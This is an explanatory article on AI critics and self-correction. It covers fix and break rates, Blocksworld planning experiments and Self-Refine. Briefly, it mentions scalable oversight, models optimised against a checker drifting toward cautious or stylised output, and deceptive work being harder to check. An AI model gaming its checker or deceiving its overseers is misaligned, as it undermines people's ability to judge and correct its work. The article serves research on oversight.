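# Do AI-written critiques improve the work they criticise, and which objections matter?

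## What a critique is, and when acting on one helps

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write code, proofs, plans and essays, and people increasingly ask them to look for faults in such work too. A critique is a text that points out supposed faults in a piece of work, and each claimed fault is an objection. An author produces the work, a critic writes the critique, and a reviser may then change the work in response. A person or a model can fill any of these roles, and one model can fill all of them. In self-critique, the same model writes the work and criticises it, with no outside information.

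A model can write a page of objections in seconds. Researchers want to know whether acting on those objections improves the work, and which ones deserve attention when nobody has time for all of them. Both answers depend on who or what receives the critique.

### One buggy function

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use a short Python program to illustrate how they trained a critic at OpenAI. A user had asked for a function that makes a list of n lists. A contractor took ChatGPT's answer and slipped a bug into it, so that everyone would know afterwards what a good critic ought to find. This is the altered program, lightly rewritten so that `list()` stands for an empty list:

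```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [list()] * n

def reverse_list(input_list):
    return input_list[:-1:]
```

The first function has a bug that is easy to miss. Python builds one empty list and repeats references to it, so a caller who asks for three lists and puts a 5 into the first finds a 5 in all three.

Suppose a critic raises three objections. The first explains the shared list, and the second is that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. Both come from the OpenAI illustration. The third, invented here, is that the function crashes when n is zero. In fact, the function correctly returns an empty list.

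The warning about zero is a false alarm, an objection to something that is right. The complaint about the name is a nitpick, true but too minor to be worth the reader's time. The second function contains a missed fault, a real error that the critic didn't mention. It is supposed to reverse a list, but its slice only drops the last item. Accepting a wrong answer as right also counts as a missed fault.

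Precision is the share of objections raised that are real faults. Here it is one in three, or two in three if we are generous and count the naming complaint. This choice matters when comparing published figures, and McAleese and colleagues report the rate of invented problems both alone and together with nitpicks. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic finds, here one of two. Severity is how much harm a fault would do if left in place, which depends on how people use the work as well as on the fault. The shared list corrupts data without any error message, but it does no harm if the caller never writes to the lists.

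Higher recall tends to come with lower precision. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. Current code reviewers show the same trade-off, and both their precision and recall are rather low. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares automated reviewers against 1,505 reference comments. The system it introduces reached a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had higher recall with two of the models tested (23–29%), but only 7–8% of its comments matched a reference comment. These figures probably understate precision somewhat, because a comment about a real fault counts as wrong if the fault is missing from the reference list.

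### Three places a critique can go

A model can use the critique to revise the program. To address the objection about the shared list, it writes `[list() for _ in range(n)]`, which improves the program by building a fresh list each time. If it also acts on the warning about zero, it might add a special case that returns `None`, and a caller that loops over the result would then crash where it used to work.

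The critique can go to a human judge, who decides whether to accept the program or how to rate it. The judge can use the objection to see where to look, and can confirm it by typing three lines into a Python prompt. A false alarm wastes the judge's time, or misleads a judge who doesn't check. This use is part of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided.

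A critique can also serve as a reward in training, without anyone having to read the objections. The critic's verdict is turned into a score, which is low for the buggy program, and training shifts the author model towards whatever scored higher. The last two routes can also be combined. The contractors in the OpenAI project belonged to the pool whose ratings train ChatGPT, and the hope was that better-informed ratings would make a better reward.

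The same critic will not suit every route. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes OpenAI's experience with automated code review, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tolerate an over-sensitive checker during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible comes first. For a reviewer that comments on programmers' work, they put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching every mistake, because people stop using a noisy tool. They add that a single checker for both jobs risks failing at both, since a model trained hard to score well with it may produce overly cautious or stylised code.

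### A warning about "false positive"

Research papers use "false positive" for two opposite mistakes. In code review, it usually means an objection to good code. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on real code changes, counts invalid suggestions as false positives, and some of the reviewers it tested made more than seven per change. In papers on planning, a false positive is a wrong plan that the checker accepted, because "positive" means the checker judged the plan correct. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the term this way and calls a correct plan that the checker rejected a false negative.

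A paper's field also doesn't reliably indicate what "false positive" means. In code review the term usually means a false alarm, but Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, use it for buggy programs that a model passed. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would think that a model almost never raises false alarms when it actually rejects most correct programs. The terms "false alarm" and "missed fault" avoid this confusion.

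### When one round of revision helps

For work that is simply right or wrong, the effect of one round of critique and revision comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the round. The fix rate f is the chance that the round turns a wrong answer into a right one. The break rate b is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, so the round adds (1 − p)f to accuracy. It takes away pb. The change in accuracy is therefore

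(1 − p)f − pb,

and the round helps only if

f / b > p / (1 − p).

The split between correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones goes back at least to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the condition in this form and stresses that the formula is exact bookkeeping for any set of answers marked before and after. It makes no assumption about how models behave. (If the round is repeated, the same two rates also govern where accuracy levels off, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives.)

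If 60 of 100 answers are right at the start, the fix rate has to be more than 1.5 times the break rate for the round to help. A round that breaks one right answer in ten loses 6 answers, so it must repair more than 6 of the 40 wrong ones to come out ahead, which is a modest requirement. If 90 are right at the start, the fix rate has to be more than 9 times the break rate. The same break rate then loses 9 answers, and the round must repair all 10 wrong ones to come out ahead.

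The table shows the effect of one procedure, with a fix rate of 48% and a break rate of 10%, on first drafts of different quality. The last column gives the break rate at which there would be no net improvement even if the fix rate were 100%.

| Share right at first | f / b must exceed | Change in accuracy (f = 48%, b = 10%) | Break rate that cancels a perfect fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | +13.2 points | 67% |
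| 75% | 3 | +4.5 points | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | −4.2 points | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | −7.1 points | 5% |

Real models fall on both sides of the break-even point. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had open-weight models reconsider their own answers to BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no reading questions. Llama-3.1-70B got about 89% right at first, then fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones. Its fix rate was about 6.4 times its break rate, but it needed about 8.4 times to break even, so it lost 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B started at about 86% and fixed only 20.7% of its wrong answers, but it gained 1.7 points because it broke just 1.4% of its right ones.

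*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) relates the fix rate and the break rate to the quality of the critic, for set-ups in which the reviser changes only the answers that the critic flags. The fix rate is the critic's recall times the chance that the reviser corrects a flagged wrong answer. The break rate is the share of right answers that the critic wrongly flags, times the chance that the reviser makes such an answer wrong.

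The procedure in the table could arise from a critic that flags 60% of wrong answers and a reviser that repairs 80% of those, so that 48% of wrong answers are fixed. The critic also flags 20% of right answers, and the reviser spoils half of those, or 10% of all right answers. If 60 answers in 100 are right, the critic flags 24 wrong ones and 12 right ones, a precision of two thirds. If 90 are right, it flags 6 wrong ones and 18 right ones, and precision falls to one quarter because the same critic has fewer wrong answers to find and more right ones to object to. With this reviser, a round fixes as many answers as it spoils when precision is about 38%, so the critic improves the first set of answers and makes the second worse. Better first drafts therefore need a critic that flags a smaller share of right answers.

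If anything, the table overstates how much strong models gain, because it holds the fix rate constant. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. The comparison covers too few models to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a better model no longer makes the easy mistakes.

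A reviser may still fail to fix an error that the critic has correctly identified, because an objection that says only "this is wrong" leaves the reviser with the harder task of finding the right answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this by telling models which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong, without giving the right option. A model that dropped its old answer and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors. Compared with unaided reflection, knowing which answers were wrong raised accuracy by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o), and models differed in how many of the flagged answers they corrected.

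Extra input meant to help a reviser can also lead it to break correct work. Reitich asked a small model, Llama 3.2, to revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them. When the request also included material from a second model, it broke 100. The experiment left out programs that failed at first, so it gives no fix rate or net effect. But it shows that the break rate depends on the whole procedure, including what the reviser reads, and not just on the model.

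The arithmetic counts every fix and every break as equal, but a round that repairs ten trivial slips and introduces one security hole has not helped. Zhang therefore adds a weight for harm. If a break does λ times as much harm as a fix does good, the required ratio becomes λp / (1 − p). The arithmetic is also hard to apply to essays and scientific papers, because nobody can sort them into right and wrong. Studies of critiques in those areas have to rely on ratings or on what people did with the comments.

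### Why easy checking does not make a good checker

Much of the optimism about AI critics rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued for this general idea in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). In computer science, solutions to the large class of problems called NP can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no program can quickly solve many of these problems. Sudoku is a familiar example, since checking a completed grid is easier than filling one in. Leike adds that spectators can see who is winning a game they could never play well, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it takes to do.

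Leike's most interesting case is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviews carry some information, but less than you might assume from the 77% figure.

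Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work built to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. Code that is unsafe to run may also be much harder to check.

An objection can be easier to check than a claim that a program is correct. Showing that a program has no faults means ruling out trouble on every possible input, while showing a particular fault takes only one input on which the program fails. If a critic finds the shared list, the judge can easily confirm the problem, even if the judge would never have spotted it. This advantage shrinks when the objection is vague or false, because there may be no quick test that settles it.

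A language model may still check badly, because the argument concerns how much work a task requires of a suitable procedure, and a model asked for its opinion may not follow that procedure. A few lines of code can check a map colouring by looking at each border in turn, whereas a language model produces text about the colouring that may or may not reflect such a check. Stechly and colleagues argue that, to the extent that a model works by something like approximate retrieval of what it has seen, the formal difficulty of the task should be largely irrelevant to the model's performance.

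The evidence that models find it easier to check work than to produce it is mixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller open models come within about 10% of the best models at telling good proofs from bad ones, though the gap in solving the problems is much wider. But the smaller models were up to 25% less consistent with themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code had taken. Their test contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not count bugs that both reviewers missed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that much work on self-improving models assumes that checking is easier, and points to cases where models produce better than they check.

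The plainest counter-evidence comes from Jin and Chen, who showed models correct and buggy versions of the same short programs and asked whether each met its specification. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one standard set when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73.2% when the prompt also asked it to explain and repair any fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Asking for an explanation and a repair is asking for a critique, and here the request itself produced more false alarms. Across the five models tested, nearly half of the explanations for wrongly rejecting a program made a broad claim that the logic was faulty, often with no example on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification. Newer models have overtaken all five, so the percentages will have changed.

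Measuring how often that happens requires a sound checker, a program that judges correctness without error, to check both the author's work and the critic's objections. Such checkers exist for planning puzzles.

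## Planning puzzles: two experiments with opposite results

Researchers at Arizona State University used planning puzzles in 2023 and 2024 to argue that language models cannot reliably improve their answers by criticising them. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported large gains from self-critique in models from October 2024. Both groups worked mainly with Blocksworld, a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades.

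### Blocksworld and its checker

Blocksworld has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before the action is possible. The hand can pick up a block from the table, or unstack it from another block, only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on the block. It can put down a block it is holding, or stack it on another block that has nothing on top.

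Suppose C sits on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A tempting plan puts A on B as soon as it can:

| Step | Action | Are the preconditions true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Yes: C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty |
| 2 | Put down C | Yes: the hand holds C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Yes: A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty |
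| 4 | Stack A on B | Yes: the hand holds A, nothing is on B |
| 5 | Pick up B | No: A is on B |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached |

A validator checks a plan by keeping a record of where every block is. Before each action, it checks the action's preconditions, then updates the record if they are met and stops if they are not. If it reaches the end of the plan, it compares the final arrangement with the goal. The plan above fails because step 5 is impossible. If the plan had ended after step 4, every action would have been possible, but B would still not be on C. A correct plan moves C to the table, stacks B on C, and then stacks A on B.

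The standard validator is VAL, a program that reads the rules and the puzzle in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. VAL is a sound checker and also an accurate critic, because it can report the first impossible action in a plan and the precondition that failed.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld puzzles. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and they then asked it in a separate request whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong. GPT-4 kept revising until it approved a plan or reached 15 rounds. It solved 40% of the puzzles with a single plan, 55% with its own critiques, and 88% when VAL, a program that checks plans, was the critic instead.

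Stechly and colleagues extended the test to three more puzzles, again with GPT-4, 100 instances of each and up to 15 rounds. In Game of 24, the model writes an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, using no more colours than necessary. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "succumb" for putting down a block. The reviser saw all its earlier answers and the critiques of them.

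| Puzzle | Single answer | After self-critique | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The last two columns come from a separate test of the critic on a mixture of right and wrong answers. (The Blocksworld rates are less certain than the others. They imply 88 mistakes in 500 verdicts, whereas the accuracy reported beside them implies 141.)

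Graph colouring shows how false alarms can ruin a loop. GPT-4 coloured 16 graphs correctly at the first attempt, but a critic that rejects 95.8% of right answers would approve fewer than one of them on average, and the loop would discard the rest and continue. When it criticised correct colourings, GPT-4 typically claimed that two points of the same colour were connected when they weren't. It did this for 72 of 100 correct colourings.

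In Game of 24, the number of puzzles solved fell by two, which could easily be chance. The gain in Blocksworld is larger, and it fits poorly with the paper's broad conclusion that self-critique makes answers worse.

GPT-4's objections were poor even in Blocksworld. Given 100 prepared plans that each contained an impossible action, it rejected 70 but correctly explained what was wrong with only 8. Of 40 such plans that it had written itself, it rejected 25 and explained none correctly. A correct verdict can therefore come with a false objection, which leads the reviser to repair the wrong step.

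Those 40 plans also show that a critic's score depends on which wrong answers it is tested on. GPT-4 rejected all 100 plans made of random actions, but it accepted 15 of the 40 impossible plans it had written itself. A test that includes many random plans will make the critic look better than it is in use. The earlier experiment makes the critic look worse than it is. Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans that came out of the loop, but the loop stops when the critic approves a plan, so most of those wrong plans will be ones the critic missed.

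### Does the content of an objection matter?

Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's critiques with those of a sound checker and varied how much feedback the reviser received. They also tried resampling, in which GPT-4 repeatedly answers the original question without seeing its earlier attempts, until the checker finds a correct answer or the attempts run out.

| Puzzle | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
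|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

They conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That is a fair reading of three of the four puzzles, but it is wrong for Blocksworld. There, naming the first error gave 87%, against 60% for "wrong" alone, and a gap of 27 points on 100 puzzles is very unlikely to be chance. Naming the first error also beat resampling, even with 25 attempts. It had also done better than "wrong" alone in the 2023 experiment, by 86% to 74%, although 50 puzzles were too few to be sure.

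A likely reason is that a Blocksworld error often shows how to fix the plan. If the hand can't pick up B because A is on it, the plan should move A first. Being told that two connected points are both red is less useful, because either point may have other neighbours that rule out the remaining colours.

Listing every error did not help further. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, give a reason to concentrate on the first error: an impossible action leaves the state of the world undefined, so later errors may only be consequences of that action.

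Resampling also requires the model to process less text, because each attempt starts from the original short prompt, while a feedback loop sends a history that grows with each round. In Game of 24, 150 fresh attempts with a sound checker solved 70% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method in which the model proposes and rates partial solutions, had a reported success rate of 74% at about the same cost.

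Later experiments with other tasks also find that a verdict is worth more than the detail, or that self-critique does no better than simpler uses of the same budget:

- *GraphInstruct* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini generate graphs that met stated constraints. Over three rounds, plain retries gave a quality score of 0.749, a pass-or-fail verdict gave 0.795, and a full account of each broken constraint gave 0.810. The verdict alone supplied three quarters of the gain.
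- *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code-writing models did better with fresh attempts than with repairs on an equal budget. For models below 7 billion parameters, feedback from running the program was actively harmful.
- Kumar and Cohen asked DeepSeek V3 to find a path between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. Five rounds of self-critique succeeded on 44% of puzzles, and a majority vote over five attempts on 45%.

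Accurate corrections can help a model a great deal, as Kumar and Cohen's own method shows. A program found the first bad step in each of the model's attempts at 60 training puzzles and added the right answer for that step to the prompt. DeepSeek V3 then solved 89% of new puzzles without a critic or checker. It solved 33% with the same prompt format but no corrections.

### A critic that checks every action

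Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used much the same loop as the Arizona group but a very different critique prompt. Their main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the loop ran as follows:

1. The model receives the rules in PDDL, 16 solved examples and a new puzzle, and writes a plan.
2. The same model receives the rules, the puzzle and the plan. For every action in turn, it has to copy out the preconditions, check whether they are true, apply the action and write down the resulting state. It ends with a verdict of correct, wrong or goal not reached.
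3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops. Otherwise the plan and the critique go into the prompt and the model tries again, up to ten times.

The critic is thus imitating a validator in prose. VAL itself scores the final plan and takes no part in the loop.

The table gives the results on several sets of puzzles. Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot has to get through rooms that may require keys. With five votes, the model writes five separate critiques of each plan and the majority verdict is used. The last column shows the same loop with VAL as the critic.

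| Puzzle set | First plan | Self-critique | With five votes | With VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | – | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | – | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | – | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | – | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | – | 52.3% |

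These samples are much larger than the Arizona group's, with 600 puzzles in each main set and 1,000 in the set with 3–7 blocks. Most of the gains are far outside the margin of error, but the gain on hard Mini-Grid puzzles is not.

The most informative experiment removed parts of the critique prompt one after another on 1,000 validation puzzles with 3–7 blocks. In each condition, about 56% of first plans were right.

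| What the critique prompt contains | Final accuracy | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, instruction to verify every action | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Only the instruction to verify every action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Only a general request to verify the plan | 57.5% | 3.4 |

With the general request, self-critique barely helped, probably because the critic approved wrong plans early. Each round takes one call for the plan and one for the critique, so 3.4 calls per puzzle amount to only 1.7 rounds, even though more than four in ten first plans were wrong and the model could have tried ten more times.

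That general request did tell the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict, known as chain of thought, but this was evidently not enough. Stechly and colleagues had found something similar when they asked GPT-4 to check answers step by step. Accuracy after self-critique rose from 3% to 32% in Game of 24, close to the 38% with a sound checker, but it went from 55% to 53% in Blocksworld and from 2% to 0% in graph colouring. A Game of 24 critic only has to work out one expression. A Blocksworld critic has to track an arrangement that changes with every action, and the DeepMind prompt makes it write that arrangement down.

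Bohnet and colleagues print a five-block trace in which a reviser responds to such a critique. One attempt reaches the goal after six actions, but then tries to pick up block b1 from the table. The critic points out that b1 is on top of b4. The next version unstacks b1 from b4 and puts it straight back. This plan is valid, and the critic approves it, but the last two actions achieve nothing. The reviser corrected the faulty step when it could have deleted it.

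### Why the results differ

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4 also gained from self-critique in Blocksworld, by 15 points. The largest drop was in graph colouring, which the DeepMind team did not test. The results do conflict on Mystery Blocksworld, where accuracy fell from 4% to 0% in one paper and rose from 22.3% to 35.2% in the other, though their versions of the puzzle were not identical.

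To find out how much the prompts mattered, Bohnet and colleagues ran the Arizona group's critique templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one solved example instead of 16:

| Language of the puzzle | Critique prompt | First plan | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Verdict in a fixed format | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Chain of thought first | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Verdict in a fixed format | 40.3% | 47.3% |
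| PDDL | Chain of thought first | 39.2% | 65.0% |

So the gain for one model on one kind of puzzle ranged from under 1 point to about 26, depending on how the researchers wrote the puzzle and asked for the critique. The Arizona group had also given its critic the rules, but in English and without a procedure for applying them. PDDL lists each action's preconditions and effects, which a critic can copy out and check one by one. More examples and the action-by-action procedure presumably account for much of the rest of the rise to 85.5%.

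The model matters too. With the DeepMind prompt, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld. Nobody ran the original GPT-4 with this prompt, so we can't say how much of the better result came from better models and how much from better instructions.

The critic still often accepted wrong plans but very rarely rejected right ones, the reverse of GPT-4's behaviour in graph colouring. Making the critic stricter helps in that situation. When the researchers took two votes and rejected any plan that didn't get both, accuracy on the validation puzzles rose from 79.7% to 84.5%, with about twice as many model calls. Five votes gave 84.6%.

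The best Blocksworld results relied on some outside help, which qualifies the claim that the method needs none. The critique prompt included eight worked examples, and the team made sure that their verdicts agreed with a validator. The examples don't seem to have mattered much, because accuracy on the validation puzzles was almost the same without them (79.5% against 79.7%).

### Could extra attempts explain the gain?

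A loop gives the model several chances to write a good plan, so accuracy might rise even if the critiques were useless. Valmeekam and colleagues concede that this could explain part of their 15-point gain.

But extra attempts only help if something picks out the good ones. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 Blocksworld answers, accuracy was 42%, compared with 40% for a single answer. When a sound checker chose among 15 fresh attempts, it was 68%. In the DeepMind ablation, the general request to verify also allowed ten more attempts but added only about 1 point, so extra attempts alone can't explain the rise to about 80%.

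It is less clear whether the model needed to read the objections or whether the critic's yes-or-no verdict would have been enough. The DeepMind ablations don't include the comparison that would test this, in which Gemini would make fresh attempts, without seeing a critique, until the same critic approved one. Results with sound checkers suggest that both the verdict and the objections help in Blocksworld, because accuracy rose from 40% to 68% with fresh attempts and to 87% when the reviser learned the first error. That may not hold for a model critic, because its objections, unlike a sound checker's, are not always true.

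### Pairing models with outside checkers

The Arizona group's remedy is to have other programs check correctness. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model suggests plans and critics examine them. "Hard" critics, such as a simulator, a set of software tests or VAL, check correctness. "Soft" critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style. A controller merges the objections into one prompt for the next attempt, and the loop outputs a plan only after every hard critic has approved it.

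With VAL as the critic, this approach reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. A sound checker guarantees that any plan it approves is correct under the rules it was given, but it can't make a weak model produce one.

One objection is that anyone who has the rules in PDDL could use an ordinary planning program instead. One such program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 puzzles in a standard Blocksworld set, taking an average of 0.12 seconds each. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that planners are far more efficient where they apply, but defend their framework for problems that no planner's language can fully express. For a travel-planning benchmark, they used separate small critics to check requirements such as staying within budget, and found that language models could write many of these critics. Bohnet and colleagues object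 that assuming a perfect checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest.

Language models can narrow this gap by translating ordinary plans into a form that a checker can read. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) reports that GPT-5 judged plans this way with about 96% accuracy, and GPT-4o with about 52%. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully capturing what the plan meant, so the whole process isn't sound even if the checker is.

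### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have made the original puzzles too easy to settle the argument. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 puzzles with 3–5 blocks, without a separate critique. The smaller o1-mini solved 96% of a set of graph-colouring problems, of which GPT-4 had solved 16%. When 97.8% of plans are already right, a round of critique has to fix wrong plans at more than 44 times the rate at which it breaks right ones to avoid lowering the score.

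Outside checking still helped a great deal on harder problems. On 110 Blocksworld puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's accuracy rose from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds of feedback from a sound checker, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. On a harder set of graph-colouring problems, accuracy rose from 64% to 94%. The study has no resampling condition for these puzzles, so the gains reflect both the feedback and the extra attempts.

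The best models have since caught up with specialised planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools or a critique loop, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. This overturns the claim that language models can't plan, but Gemini failed nearly a third of the tasks even with the original names, and the researchers still used VAL to check the plans.

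Adding a critic to a current system may not improve it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of prompting and three agent designs across four models. Among agents that carried out their plans one action at a time, neither a critic nor a memory of past reflections improved on a simpler loop of reasoning and acting. No prompting method produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It tested each combination of model and method on only 50 tasks, and some methods raised success by as much as 20 points for particular models.

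Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems identified this in fewer than 10% of cases. A checker that only tests plans would correctly reject every plan for these tasks, but it would never establish that they were impossible.

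## Revising answers without an outside check

A program can check the answer to a planning puzzle against the puzzle's rules. Most chatbot requests, such as drafting an email or answering a common-sense question, have no such rules, so a model revising its answer alone has only its own critique to guide it. In early 2023, researchers reported large gains from this kind of revision. By October, others had shown that some of those gains came from help the model would not have in ordinary use.

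### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as author, critic and reviser, with a separate prompt for each job:

1. The model answers the task.
2. The feedback prompt shows examples of answers with comments on them, then asks for comments on the model's own answer. The example comments point to a particular phrase or line and propose a change to it.
3. The rewrite prompt contains the task, every earlier draft with its critique, and examples of comments followed by better drafts. The model then writes a new draft.

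The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until its critique indicates that the draft is good enough, up to four rounds. In one example, the model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its critique describes the loop as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the model uses in the next version.

The table gives GPT-4's results on the seven tasks.

| Task | What the score measures | First answer | After Self-Refine |
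|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Invent an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Make code readable | Well-named variables, judged by GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Write a text using 20–30 given words | Coverage of the words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speed up a program | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solve maths word problems | Right answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

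Except on the task with given words, all the large gains were in judged quality. The preference scores also make the gains look bigger than they are. The two figures for conversation are shares of head-to-head comparisons and add up to 100, so a "gain" of 49 points means that judges preferred the revision about three times in four. The headline average of about 20 points combines such figures with changes in accuracy.

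Still, some of the improvement was real. In blind comparisons, people preferred the revised outputs to all four fresh attempts by the same model. The content of the critique also mattered, at least on some tasks. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of texts, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The difference was smaller when it sped up programs, where it scored 27.5 with specific comments and 24.8 with generic ones.

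In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Even if every objection it raised was justified, it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues found that gains in maths rose above 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model.

### Taking away the answer key

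Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to remove that kind of outside help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model criticised its answer and tried again only if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with this rule, then without it, for up to two rounds. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

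| Model and questions | Single answer | Stops when right | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key keeps the break rate at zero because the model revises only wrong answers. However bad the critiques are, accuracy can't fall. It changes by (1 − p)f, where p is the initial accuracy and f is the share of wrong answers corrected. On CommonSenseQA, a model that crossed off each rejected option and guessed again would correct half its wrong answers in two rounds. That would have taken GPT-3.5 to about 88% without any critique, compared with the 89.7% it reached.

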